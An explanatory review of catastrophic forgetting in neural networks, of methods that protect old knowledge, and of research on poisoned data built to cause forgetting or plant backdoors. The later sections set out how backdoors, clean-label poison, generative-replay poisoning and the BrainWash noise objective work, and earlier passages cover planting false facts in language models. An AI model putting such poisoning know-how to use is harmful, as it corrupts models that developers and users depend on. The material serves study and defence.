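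The best predictor of leakage was how surprising the key word had been to the model before training. Leakage usually followed when the model had given the word a probability below about 1 in 1,000, and there was very little above that level. The pattern appeared in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. In PaLM 2 it was already visible after three presentations, even when they were 20 training steps apart. Surprise predicted leakage much less well when the researchers placed the text in the model's context instead of training on it.

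Training a network on false facts can reduce its accuracy more when the training text also contains unrelated true facts. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights on 3,000 passages containing false facts about 50 famous people. Each false fact appeared about 60 times. The original model answered 65.8% of questions about these people correctly. Training on false facts alone lowered its accuracy to 61.5%. Adding correct facts about other subjects lowered it further, to 50.7% with the smallest amount and 44.5% with the largest.

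Rezaei and colleagues suggest that the extra material made the passages longer and more diverse, which fits the earlier finding that varied examples teach invented facts better than repeated statements do. The result suggests that adding true text to a document may not dilute the false text in it. However, the experiment does not show which part of the context mattered, and longer passages also gave the model more text to train on. After training on false claims about some people, the model also did worse on the same kinds of question about people the passages had not mentioned.

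Much of the correct knowledge survived in the corrupted model. Negative preference optimization, which trains a model to give the bad passages a lower probability than the corrupted model gave them, raised accuracy from 44.5% to 63.9% without showing the model any correct facts about the 50 people. The cruder method of training the model to have a high loss on the same passages lowered accuracy from 44.5% to 38.0% and often replaced the false answer with another wrong one. Facts that the original model had learned well were the easiest to restore.

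None of the three methods the researchers tried could repair another kind of corruption. They took passages based on Wikipedia and replaced common names with those of five famous people, so that every "John", for instance, became Nelson Mandela. Accuracy on questions about the five fell from 67.3% to 30.9%, and the best repair method raised it only to 32.4%. This damage may have been harder to reverse because swapped names attach a person to hundreds of unrelated events, whereas a false birthplace gives a model only one wrong answer to unlearn. However, the failure of the three methods does not prove that the model had lost the knowledge.

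Training can also change how a model uses its stored facts without contradicting any of them. Wu and colleagues had a small Qwen model memorise invented pairs of names joined by a meaningless symbol. They then trained it briefly on 50 pairs per relationship with a single meaningful question, such as who someone's mother was. The model answered 76% of such questions correctly for pairs left out of this second stage. In one test, training on a single pair produced a similar result. The researchers warn that an attacker could attach a harmful meaning in the same way. For example, a model that has learned the name of someone's mother could also describe her as abusive. A search for statements that contradict known facts would not detect this attack.

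### Damage to unrelated facts

*In Praise of Stubbornness* (Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues, 2025) found that training a language model on contradictions can make it forget unrelated facts. The researchers taught GPT-2 Small, an early language model, 2,000 facts and then 1,000 more that did not conflict with them. It still answered about 93% of the original 2,000 correctly. After they trained it on 1,000 statements that contradicted the second set, its accuracy on the original, unrelated facts fell to 18%. A larger GPT-2 model and GPT-J, which has 6 billion weights, showed the same tendency.

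The researchers tried to protect old knowledge by changing only the neurons that earlier training had used least. With ten contradictory facts, one such restriction preserved 91% of the old knowledge, but the model learned only 2% of the contradictions. With 1,000 contradictory facts, it preserved 22% and the model learned 28%. When the researchers instead changed only the neurons most relevant to the new facts, the model learned nearly all of them but lost much of its old knowledge.

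Surprisingly, ten contradictions did more damage than 1,000. After ordinary fine-tuning on ten contradictory facts, the model kept 11% of the original knowledge, compared with 24% after 100 and 18% after 1,000. Training hard on a few similar sentences may have caused much of the harm, regardless of what they claimed.

In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked which correct facts are most at risk. They built a graph of 432,562 facts, linking any two that share a person, place or other entity. They then trained models on false replacements, such as Lyon for the capital of France, along with several hundred other questions intended to limit side effects. They retested each model on facts it had answered correctly before the training, up to five links from the replaced ones.

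Facts with popular answers (answers that many other facts in the graph share) were the most likely to become wrong in all four models, which had between 2 billion and 31 billion weights. Updates to popular facts also tended to cause wider damage, although this pattern was clear in only one model. Confusion between similar names explained little, because pairs of entities with nearly identical names made up less than 1% of the pairs, even though their error rate was about 64%.

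Zhang and colleagues suggest that popular facts share more of the model's internal machinery with other knowledge. Training on them disturbed attention more in the three models tested, which is consistent with that idea but does not establish it. Guessing could also contribute. A model that has not learned where someone was born might output "United States" and be right. The test would count this as knowledge, although a small change in the model could change the answer. Gradients offer another way to predict which facts are at risk. *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports that examples whose gradients strongly oppose an update are more prone to forgetting.

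It is also doubtful that most of the errors spread along the links. In a Qwen model with 9 billion weights, 94% of previously correct answers became wrong one link away from an update, and 75% five links away. In a separate test with 100 false updates at once, 90% of the model's correct answers became wrong despite sharing no entity with the updates. Damage this broad suggests that the update disturbed factual recall as a whole, and that popular facts were the most vulnerable. The main experiment used only 50 unrelated questions to check for a general decline.

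### Contradiction or the size of the update

Contradictory facts might damage a network because they contradict what it has already learned, or only because learning them requires a larger change. In a note, Clemente and colleagues report that in ordinary fine-tuning their models needed twice as many passes to learn contradictory facts as to learn new ones, which suggests the second explanation.

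A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, and training must raise the probability of the wanted answer to 0.99. That probability starts at 0.5 if the fact is unfamiliar, but at 0.01 if the model is already 99% sure of the other answer. The network computes these probabilities from a score for each answer. The wanted answer's score minus the other's equals log(p ÷ (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the wanted answer. This difference has to rise from 0 to 4.6 for the unfamiliar fact and from −4.6 to 4.6, twice as far, for the contradicted one. If the weights also moved twice as far in the same direction, the curvature formula would predict four times as much damage to old knowledge.

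Clemente and colleagues partly controlled for this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They used the same training settings for both kinds of fact. The models learned fewer of the contradictory facts but still lost much of their unrelated knowledge, so extra passes cannot be the whole explanation. However, the same number of steps can change the weights more when a model assigns a high probability to the old answer, because the error is larger and so is the gradient. The appendix to *In Praise of Stubbornness* cites work by Huang and colleagues, who linked the damage from repeated edits to growth in the edited weights. Limiting that growth let them make more edits with less harm.

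Other experiments show that contradiction alone does not determine the damage, because they kept the false claims the same and the damage still varied widely. O'Neill and colleagues, for example, compared repeated statements with varied examples, although the size of the updates also differed. Rezaei and colleagues found that the same false facts lowered the model's accuracy by either 4 or 21 percentage points, depending on what surrounded them.

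Sun and colleagues came closer to isolating a cause in their 2025 study of leakage. They rewrote the 48 texts that had leaked most, adding intermediate phrases that made the surprising word much easier to predict. Leakage fell by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original texts. Simple rewordings and added logical consequences reduced leakage less. Since the rewrites left the claims unchanged, surprise seems to matter more for leakage than falsity does.

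In PaLM 2, leakage rose with how well the model memorised the text, as one would expect if learning a surprising word required a larger update. Leakage did not follow memorisation in Llama and Gemma, so surprise is not simply a measure of update size. Sun and colleagues say they could not find the mechanism.

They also reduced leakage by cancelling the largest 8% of the weight changes after training. In PaLM 2, this cut leakage by a median of 96% and left memory of the text largely intact. In the 2024 study, Sun and colleagues had done almost the opposite, keeping only the largest 15% of the accumulated changes every 500 training steps and cancelling the rest. This nearly erased the false stories, while the model continued to learn its main task.

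The difference probably comes from how concentrated the false text was. In the 2024 test of this method, a false story appeared at most once in 25 steps, so most of the largest changes came from the main task. In the follow-up, every step included the new text for 20 to 40 steps, and keeping only the largest 15% of changes preserved both the memory and the leakage. A filter that removes scattered falsehoods could therefore fail to remove those trained in a concentrated burst.

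Zhang and colleagues instead limited changes in the model's outputs by adding a penalty, based on KL divergence, for changing its answers to a small set of anchor questions. In the main test on the 9-billion-weight Qwen model, the average share of correct answers that became wrong fell from 80% to 68% with popular facts as anchors and to 75% with random ones. On another set of updates, popular anchors reduced the share from 90% to 41%. The choice of anchors matters, since random anchors raised the share from 9% to 35% in one test on a Gemma model. The reductions show that the harm from the same false facts depends partly on how training constrains the model.

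The effect of contradiction is hard to separate completely from the effect of update size, because a model cannot accept a contradiction without changing its answer. In the two-answer example, learning the unfamiliar fact produces a KL divergence of about 1.6, and learning the contradictory one produces about 4.5. A fair comparison could use a set of 36 contradictions and 64 facts the model already knows, which would change its outputs by about as much, on average, as 100 unfamiliar facts. If the mixed set still did more damage to unrelated knowledge after the model had learned both sets equally well, contradiction would have an effect of its own. None of these experiments made that comparison, so the larger change that contradictions require is still enough to explain much of the damage.

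## Training methods that protect old knowledge

The surest way to prevent forgetting is to train on the old and new data together, which is how the two-weight network could have fitted both of its examples. For a large model, this means repeating most of an expensive training run, and the developer may no longer have the old data. Continual-learning methods protect old knowledge more cheaply by penalising changes to important weights, replaying a sample of old examples, keeping the network's outputs steady, or storing new knowledge in separate weights.

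### Measuring forgetting

The usual measure of forgetting is backward transfer (BWT), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (2017). Researchers test a model on each task just after it has learned that task, and again at the end of the whole sequence. BWT is the average change:

BWT = sum over earlier tasks of (final accuracy − accuracy just after learning) ÷ number of earlier tasks

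Suppose a model learns three tasks. Its accuracy is 90% on the first task just after learning it and 80% on the second just after learning that one. After it learns the third, its accuracy on the first two is 70% and 75%. The changes are −20 and −5 percentage points, so BWT, their average, is −12.5 points. The third task doesn't count because no training followed it. A positive BWT would mean that later training had improved average accuracy on the earlier tasks.

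*A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning* (2024) reports results for a network that learned ten kinds of photographed object a few at a time, with no protection against forgetting. Its BWT was −96.4 when it had to choose among all ten kinds and −46.2 when it was told which task each test image came from.

A model can have a good backward transfer (BWT) score and still perform poorly. A frozen network scores zero, which means no forgetting, because it learns nothing new. *Rethinking Continual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) reports that one method in an industrial inspection benchmark improved on earlier tasks, but its accuracy was close to chance throughout. Researchers therefore report average final accuracy alongside BWT.

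BWT also misses any damage that occurs before a task is first measured. In *ContinualDrive* (2026), a series of updates to a self-driving planner called PlanTF produced a BWT of only −0.007, but the final planner's score in simulated driving was 0.135 lower than before the updates. Nearly all of the loss had already happened when the planner was first tested on what each update taught it. Averages can also hide changes in both directions. In the main run, an update typically changed the outcome of 26% to 29% of the scenarios it was not meant to affect, either from success to failure or the reverse, while the overall success rate fell by 0.6 to 6 percentage points.

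Forgetting is harder to measure in language models, because most of what they can forget was never a separate task in the sequence. Researchers usually compare a model's scores on general benchmarks before and after training. At a seminar in October 2025, 23 researchers discussed the need for efficient measures of what such models forget, according to the seminar's report, *Deep Continual Learning in the Foundation Model Era*. A low score may also mean that a model still has a skill but fails to use it unaided. In *When Skills Remain But Access Fails* (2026), a language model's unaided score on an earlier skill fell to zero, but when told which skill to use, it still got 77% to 84% of the answers right, depending on the training method. That ability also declined with further training.

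### Protecting important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which DeepMind researchers introduced in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), makes important weights harder to change. After the network has learned the old task, the software records the value of every weight and estimates its importance. It then trains on the new task with a modified loss, which *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) gives as:

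total loss = new loss + (λ ÷ 2) × sum over weights of: importance × (weight − old weight)²

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty has the same form as the curvature formula for the rise in old loss, with a separate curvature for each weight.

The importance of a weight is its Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's predictions respond to a small change in that weight. *World Model for Battery Degradation Prediction Under Non-Stationary Aging* (2026) describes the usual approximation, the average squared gradient over the old data. A careful calculation draws the target outputs from the network's own predictions, because the true targets would give an importance of zero wherever the network fits them perfectly.

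In the two-weight example, both weights have an importance of 1. The new example pulls the first weight towards −1, and the penalty pulls it back towards 0.5. With λ = 1 the two pulls are equally strong, so the first weight settles halfway, at −0.25. The second weight stays at 0.5, as before. The network then outputs 0.25 on the old input, where the target is 1, and −0.25 on the new input, where the target is −1.

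Changing λ improves one output only by worsening the other. At λ = 10, the old output rises to 0.86, but the new output is 0.36, which has the wrong sign. At λ = 0.1, the new output is −0.86, close to its target, but the old output falls to −0.36.

The weights (−1, 2) would fit both examples, but EWC can't reach them because it penalises each weight separately. The old output stays the same if the first weight falls and the second rises by the same amount, but only the full table of curvatures shows this. EWC keeps only the table's diagonal, one number per weight, because the full table for a network with a billion weights would have a billion billion entries.

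Gradient projection memory avoids this by storing the directions that matter to old inputs and removing them from every new gradient. For the two-weight network, the stored direction is (1, 1). Each step can then only lower one weight and raise the other by the same amount, and training arrives at (−1, 2) without reusing the old example. However, every task uses up directions, and a two-weight network has none left after these two examples.

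Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated DeepMind's tests on altered images of handwritten digits, in a paper also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*. They found that EWC greatly reduced forgetting but slightly slowed learning on new tasks. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own method, which keeps old examples and corrects any training step that would raise the loss on them, did significantly better than EWC and needed less computation.

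### Replay

Replay mixes old examples into the new training data. In the two-weight network, replaying the one old example is enough for training to reach the weights (−1, 2), which fit both targets.

An early version for image classifiers, *iCaRL* (2016), keeps a few images of every class the network has learned. According to *Incremental Class Learning using Variational Autoencoders with Similarity Learning* (2021), it chooses the images whose internal representations are closest to the average for their class. When new classes arrive, the network trains on the new and stored images together, with a penalty for losing its earlier ability to tell the old classes apart. iCaRL assigns a new image to the class whose stored images are, on average, most like it. It stores images rather than their representations because the representations would go out of date as the weights changed.

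How well replay works depends on how many images the store can hold for each class. In the 2024 comparison of BWT values, a store of 500 images improved BWT from −96.4 to −45.4 with ten classes (50 images per class), from −89.7 to −74.8 with 100 classes (five per class), and only from −78.9 to −75.2 with 200 classes (two or three per class).

Even small amounts of replay can help language models. In *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026), researchers trained a model on one repeated solution per problem, which left its new skill fragile. The model lost an extra 13.1 points during later training. When one sixteenth of each batch came from the model's own earlier training texts, the extra loss was 1.1 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers did not try replay in their harsher tests. *Frozen in Time* (2026) reports a similar benefit from a small share of old data in a model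 of physical systems.

In *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026), a compact language model learned to turn written requests into settings for a computing platform, one family of requests at a time. As it learned later families, it began to leave out required clauses and add settings that didn't exist when handling earlier ones. Replay nearly eliminated the problem and brought the model within 0.05 of the average score from training on all the families together.

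Storing old examples protects earlier skills only while those examples are kept. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a simulated car learned to park in a series of different layouts. One learning algorithm kept its earlier skills while enough old samples remained stored, but two others lost them soon after the task changed.

A developer who can't keep old data can train a second network to generate examples like it. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel (2024) point out in *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning* that this generator must itself be designed and trained, and that another network is needed to label what it produces. Any errors in the generated examples also enter the training data.

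### Distillation

Distillation trains one network to reproduce another's outputs. In learning without forgetting, the best-known version for continual learning, a network is trained to reproduce the outputs of an earlier copy of itself. Before training on a new task, the software runs the new inputs through the network and records its outputs. During training, it penalises departures from those outputs while the network learns the new labels, so the method needs no old data.

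This method can be weak when the new inputs reveal little about the old knowledge. In the two-weight example, the old network outputs 0.5 on the new input. If the software gives that answer and the new target of −1 equal weight, the network ends at (−0.25, 0.5), the same compromise as with EWC. Zhang and colleagues avoided this weakness by measuring changes on anchor questions, which are chosen old questions.

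A language model can also act as its own teacher. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026), the teacher is the model with a worked example in its context, and the student is the same model without the example. The student trains on its own answers, which should keep it close to its existing behavior, as reinforcement learning did in *RL's Razor*. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes near-seamless continual learning as a claimed benefit of self-distillation and studies cases where the method fails. Those cases involve models being trained to improve their own reasoning, so they don't show whether self-distillation prevents forgetting.

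### Separate weights for new knowledge

If the software freezes the old weights and adds a new module for each task, training cannot overwrite anything. The two-weight network could keep (0.5, 0.5) for the old input and use a second pair of weights for the new one. The drawbacks, according to Janetzky and colleagues, are that the network keeps growing and that the system usually has to identify which task an input belongs to in order to use the right module.

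Adapters are small modules of this kind, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is the most common version for language models. Removing a LoRA adapter restores the original model exactly. But while the adapter is attached, it affects old inputs as well as new ones, so the combined model can still forget. *Scalable Strategies for Continual Learning with Replay* (2025) merged each adapter into the main weights before starting the next, so the adapter could no longer simply be detached. The paper notes that LoRA's small size limits damage to old tasks but may leave too little room to learn a very different new one.

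Sparse updates change only a few of the weights in a large network. They protect old knowledge if it depends on different weights from the new knowledge. This is not true of the two-weight network, where the only weight that affects the new output also affects the old one.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a language model whose design makes this separation easier. They replaced one of its 22 feed-forward layers with a memory of a million slots. For each piece of text it processes, the model looks up the few slots that match best. Simply training every slot the model looked up still caused catastrophic forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar. The researchers therefore gave each slot a score:

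score = share of this batch's lookups × log( ÷ (background batches that use the slot + 1))

The background consisted of 1,000 batches of general text. Suppose one slot receives 2% of the lookups for a new fact but also appears in 900 background batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1,001 ÷ 901), or about 0.002. A slot that receives 1% of the lookups but appears in only nine background batches scores about 0.046. Training changes the second slot first because it is far more specific to the new fact. For single facts, Lin and colleagues changed only the 500 highest-scoring slots at each step.

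In one experiment, models with about 1.3 billion weights learned 1,000 facts in sequence and were then tested on general-knowledge questions from a separate benchmark. Ordinary fine-tuning reduced the score by 89% and LoRA by 71%, but sparse memory fine-tuning reduced it by only 11% while learning at least as much. The sparse method used a different optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, but it still forgot less when all three methods used the same one.

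Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, tried to add such a memory to an already trained model, Qwen-2.5 with half a billion weights. They replaced three of its feed-forward layers with memory layers and retrained the new parts on general instructions to repair the damage. The altered model then learned new facts with less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning caused. They also tried another way of scoring slots, which helped with one set of questions but led to slightly more forgetting with another. The paper presents its results only as curves for one small model, so they give little idea of how well the approach would work on a large one.

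### Nested Learning and Hope

In *Nested Learning*, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) store knowledge in weights that update at different rates. Their design replaces a feed-forward block with a chain of blocks. Some update often and adapt quickly to new text, while others update rarely and hold more lasting knowledge. If a fast-updating block overwrites something, the network may recover part of it from a slower one. The prototype, called Hope, combines this chain with a version of Google's earlier Titans memory that learns how to update itself.

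The researchers adapted Llama 3 models with 3 billion and 8 billion weights to the design and trained them further on 15 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They then tested how well the models classified text as new categories were added, with 70 to 150 categories in each test. Hope did better than both EWC and the same Llama models without the new blocks, though the paper gives these results only as charts.

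In another test, the models had to learn to translate two unfamiliar languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other from material in the context. The ordinary model did much worse than when it learned each language separately. A version of Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched the ordinary model's results from learning them separately.

At 1.3 billion weights, a Hope model trained from scratch averaged 58.0 on language and common-sense tests, compared with 53.4 for a standard transformer, the usual design for language models. This supports Hope as a general design, but the tests do not measure forgetting. Behrouz and colleagues write that catastrophic forgetting remains unsolved in general. They see it as a natural result of limited capacity, because a network has to discard something to make room for new information. Gabe Goodhart, the IBM engineer, also says the results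 do not solve the problem.

### Machine data at Bosch

Manufacturers often want models that keep learning, for example to predict when a machine needs maintenance, but they can be unable to store the data because there is too much of it or because rules restrict its use. Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) tested a possible solution at the engineering company Bosch, in a later version of *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*. Their method, ReCL, reconstructs old examples from the network's own weights and replays them.

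The 2024 preprint describes software that reconstructs training inputs from a network's weights. Gradient descent tends to make the weights of certain kinds of network approximately equal to a weighted sum of the gradients from their training examples. The software starts with random inputs, assigns them labels and adjusts the inputs until their gradients add up to the network's weights. In the two-weight network, the gradient of the output is the input, so if training started from weights of zero, the weights (0.5, 0.5) would show that the old input pointed in the direction (1, 1). Replaying any input in that direction, with the network's own output as its target, would protect the old answer.

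Janetzky and colleagues tested ReCL on public image collections and a public industrial dataset, then on Bosch data from a high-volume precision-machining process and on a stream of machine data. The abstract reports large gains in every experiment but doesn't say how large, and outsiders cannot easily check results on a company's internal data. ReCL can be added to other methods, such as EWC. But it is risky for a company that deletes data for confidentiality, because it relies on the weights still containing a recoverable version of that data.

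### When the protected knowledge is false

All of these methods assume that the data has not been deliberately corrupted. They cannot check whether an old answer is worth protecting, so they can also preserve errors that the network has already learned from poisoned data.

Suppose the owner of the two-weight network discovers that its first example was false and that the input (1, 1) should have produced 0. Ordinary training on the corrected example lowers the output from 1 to 0. With EWC at λ = 1, the penalty pulls the weights back towards their old values, and the output stops at about 0.33. With replay, if the false example is still in the store, the network trains on targets of 1 and 0 for the same input and settles on 0.5. Learning without forgetting gives the same result if the old answer and the correction count equally. A frozen module would keep outputting 1 whenever the system used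 it.

The owner could remove the false example from the store and turn off the penalty during the correction, but only after finding out which example was false. New data can also be false. If the second example's target of −1 was the false one, replay taught it to the network perfectly. EWC blocked half of the change, but it would also have blocked half of a true correction. Transformer warns that bad actors could easily corrupt a language model that updated itself on every piece of user feedback. Once such a model had learned a falsehood, the next round of EWC or replay could protect that falsehood along with the model's other knowledge.

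## Poisoned data designed to cause forgetting

Ordinary new data can make a network forget, so an attacker who chooses the data carefully should be able to make it forget much more. Since 2020, several research groups have built such attacks against networks that learn one task after another. Some only require the attacker to blur a batch of photographs, while others require a full copy of the network's weights or control over the code that trains it.

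### Why a sequence is easier to poison

When a developer trains on one pooled dataset, the clean examples limit the effect of the false ones. Suppose the two-weight network trains on nine copies of its old example, the input (1, 1) with the target 1, and one false copy with the target −1. Its output settles at the average target, 0.8, which is close to the right answer. If the network instead trains on the false copy alone as a later task, there are no clean examples to counteract it, and training continues until the output is −1.

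When a network learns tasks in sequence, an attacker can also corrupt all of its training data for a while. Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, imagine a company that keeps training a model on data from several suppliers. One supplier could never corrupt most of a large pooled dataset, but it might provide all the data for one small task. Most defences against poisoning then fail because they assume that only a small part of the training data is bad.

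### False memories through a backdoor

In *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) used a backdoor to make a network misread images from a task it had already learned. The network used EWC to protect its old knowledge. It learned five tasks, each of which was to recognise handwritten digits with the pixels rearranged in a different fixed order. The attacker left the first task alone. In each of the other four, images with a small grey square and a wrong label made up 1% of the training data.

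After the fifth task, the network still recognised 98.0% of ordinary images from the first task, about the same as without the attack. When half of the test images carried the square, accuracy fell to 68.6%. Since the attack did not affect the ordinary half, the network must have recognised only about 39% of the marked images. Poisoning just the last task did less harm, and the same calculation gives about 85% for the marked images. In a second experiment, where each task was to tell two digits apart, poisoning the last task worked as well as poisoning all four. Either way, the network recognised about 54% of the marked images, little better than guessing.

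Umer and colleagues call this forgetting and write that the attacker controls how much the network forgets by marking more or fewer test images. But the network's results on ordinary images show that it had kept its knowledge of the first task. To make the network fail in use, an attacker has to mark each image it receives. The experiment is more interesting as evidence that poison in one task can change the network's answers on another task that the attacker never touched.

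The researchers also argue that EWC makes the problem worse, because it protects the false association along with everything else. Their experiments do not test this, because the attacker poisoned the last task in every version and no clean training followed.

Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024), in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, planted three well-known kinds of backdoor in a network during the first of five tasks. They then trained it on clean photographs using learning without forgetting, a method for protecting earlier knowledge. All three backdoors stopped working after two or three more tasks, so forgetting can erase an attacker's work as well as useful knowledge.

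To make a backdoor last, Guo and colleagues looked for parts of a network that later training barely changes. In a small network that learned five pairs of digits in turn, a few units hardly changed from the first task to the last. The weights also changed less under methods that penalise changes. On the researchers' measure, the average change was 3.93 with EWC and 9.52 with a method that replays old examples. They then tied the backdoor to the stable parts and report high success rates with six continual-learning methods.

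These lasting backdoors need far more than poisoned data. In one version, the developer unknowingly trains with code in which the attacker has altered the loss calculation. In the other, the attacker controls the whole training process for one task. Developers often reuse public code and models, and Guo and colleagues cite more than 600 million model downloads from Hugging Face in August 2023. But someone who can rewrite a developer's training code could do damage in many other ways, so these results provide little evidence about the danger from bad data alone.

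### Poison aimed at one earlier task

An attacker who has examples from an old task can mislabel them and slip them into the training data for a new one. Li and Ditzler tested this in *Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks Against Continual Learning Neural Networks* (2022) on a network that learned handwritten digits, then pictures of clothing, then Japanese characters. When trained with elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on clean data, the network ended with 66.7% accuracy on the digits. When mislabelled digits made up 10% of the later training data, accuracy fell to 4.8%, which is worse than guessing among ten classes. Accuracy on the other two tasks changed by less than two percentage points.

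The wrong labels did not have to outnumber right ones here, because the later tasks contained no correctly labelled digits at all.

A person checking pictures of clothing would quickly notice mislabelled digits among them. Li and Ditzler therefore designed a clean-label version of the attack, which makes small changes to the new task's own images and keeps their correct labels. The attacker adjusts these images until training on them moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on a mislabelled digit would.

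The two-weight network shows why this can work. Training on the new input (1, −1) with the target −1 did not change the old output, because the dot product of the old and new inputs was zero. Suppose an attacker changes the new input to (1.3, −0.7) but keeps the same target. The dot product with the old input is now 0.6, and training lowers the old output from 1 to 0.64. The network still outputs −1.19 for the unaltered new input, close to the target of −1, so a test on the new task would show only a small error.

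In Li and Ditzler's experiment, the disguised poison was much less effective than the mislabelled digits. Accuracy on the digits fell from 66.7% to 56.3% when altered images made up 10% of the later data, and to 53.3% when they made up 15%. The attacker also needed the network's current weights and data from both the old task and the new one.

The damage sometimes spread beyond the targeted task. In a test with digits rotated by different angles, the network used synaptic intelligence, another method that penalises changes to important weights. With 20% of the later data poisoned, accuracy fell from 59.0% to 44.8% on the first task, which was the target, and from 69.6% to 61.2% on the second. All five tasks involved the same ten digits, so the network probably used many of the same weights for them.

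In a follow-up, *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023; the paper prints Li's name as Liu), the same two researchers measured how much the attacker's access matters. The strongest attacker again had the weights and the old data. The weakest knew neither the weights nor the network's design, and had only other examples from the old task, which it used to train a substitute network.

The substitute worked about as well against generative replay, in which a second network generates old examples to train the first. Poisoning 1% of the data for the last two tasks lowered accuracy on the first pair of digits from 87.1% to 71.9% for the strongest attacker and 72.5% for the weakest. The attacker's access made more difference against EWC on rotated digits, where poisoning 5% lowered accuracy from 63.2% to 55.7% for the strongest attacker and 59.6% for the weakest. Keeping the weights secret is therefore only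 a partial defence, at least if outsiders can obtain similar data.

The disguised poison had little effect on colour photographs. Even when the attacker had full access and poisoned 5% of the data, accuracy on the first task fell only from 78.3% to 75.6%. Apart from street photographs of house numbers, these were the most realistic images in the study. On the house numbers, the same attack lowered accuracy from 71.0% to 59.8%.

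Liu and Ditzler also checked whether simple filters could find the poisoned images. In a test with the digits 0 and 1, one filter removed the 5% of images furthest from the average for their class. It caught 98% of the mislabelled images but only 8% of the disguised ones, hardly more than removing images at random would have caught. On photographs, however, a filter that examined the network's internal activity caught 58% of the altered images.

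### Poisoning generated replay

With generative replay, false data can do damage when the classifier learns it in the current task, and again in every later task if the generator reproduces it. In *Poisoning Generative Replay in Continual Learning to Promote Forgetting*, Kang, Shi and Zhang (2023) designed an attack that does nearly all of its harm in later tasks. The attacker can change only the current task's data and can't see the victim's networks, but needs to train substitute networks with a similar design.

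The attacker first plants a backdoor by mislabeling some training images and adding a trigger with a different pattern to each. The classifier still does well on ordinary test images, so the developer has no reason to suspect anything.

The generator then learns to imitate the poisoned data. It reproduces the general look of the images and their labels but loses fine details that vary between images, including the triggers. When it later produces examples for replay, some are ordinary-looking images with wrong labels. The classifier trains on these and begins to misclassify test images from the old task, even those without a trigger. The developer may have deleted the original data by then.

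The attack depends on a trigger that the generator can't copy, and such a trigger was hard to find. The generators easily reproduced a fixed white square, and one even reproduced squares, triangles and circles in random colours and positions. Simple mislabelling also failed, because the damage showed too soon. When Kang and colleagues mislabelled 25% of the images in a digit experiment, accuracy on the current task dropped below 20% from the second task onwards.

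Kang and colleagues report that their method worked on four standard datasets. Their explanation implies that it would not cause forgetting in a system that replays its original images instead of generated ones. The system would still have a backdoor, because the triggers would stay attached to the wrong labels, but ordinary images would be unaffected.

### BrainWash

*BrainWash* (Abbasi, Nooralinejad and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack meant to cause as much forgetting as possible without using any data from earlier tasks. The attacker has a copy of the network's weights and can alter the data for its next task, but does not know which method the victim uses to prevent forgetting. In the paper's example, a home robot learns about a new room from poisoned data and forgets the rooms it already knew.

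Without old data, the attacker cannot directly measure what the network has forgotten, so the first step is to reconstruct some. The software adjusts an image until the network confidently assigns it to one of the old classes, favouring images as smooth as real photographs. Many image networks store averages of their internal activity from training, and the software also favours images that produce similar averages. Janetzky and colleagues' method at Bosch uses reconstructed examples to protect old knowledge, whereas this attack uses them as targets.

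The second step is to choose noise to add to the new images. This involves two problems, one inside the other. For any choice of noise, the attacker has to work out what the weights would be after the victim trained on the noisy images. The attacker then looks for the noise whose resulting weights give the highest score:

score = loss on reconstructed old images − η × loss on clean new images

Both losses are measured on the network after the simulated training, and a fixed bound limits how far the noise can change any pixel. η sets how much weight the attacker gives to the new task. A "reckless" attacker sets it to zero and tries only to cause forgetting. A "cautious" attacker uses a positive value, so that the network still learns the new task reasonably well and the victim is less likely to notice.

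An exact solution would have to trace the effect of every pixel through the entire training run, which is impractical. Abbasi and colleagues therefore simulated only the very beginning of training. They also left out the protection method, since the attacker doesn't know what it is.

The main tests used CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, split into ten tasks with only the tenth poisoned. The results below are for EWC. A noise bound of 0.1 means that no pixel can change by more than a tenth of the range from black to white.

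| Data for the tenth task | BWT at bound 0.1 | BWT at bound 0.3 | Accuracy on the tenth task at bound 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | −5.2 | −5.2 | 68.3% |
| Random noise | −5.1 | −12.2 | 57.5% |
| Cautious attacker | −9.5 | −24.7 | 42.2% |
| Reckless attacker | −12.6 | −29.1 | 25.5% |

At the smaller bound, random noise had almost no effect, while the reckless attacker's noise more than doubled the forgetting. So the design of the noise matters much more than its amount. In the two-weight example, changing the new input to (1.3, −0.7) lowered the old output. An equal and opposite change, to (0.7, −1.3), would raise it to 1.19. Random changes partly cancel out because some raise the old output and others lower it, but an attacker can choose changes that all move it in the same direction.

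At the larger bound, random noise also increased forgetting, by 7 points compared with 24 for the reckless attacker. Part of the attack's effect at this bound may therefore come simply from training on badly damaged images.

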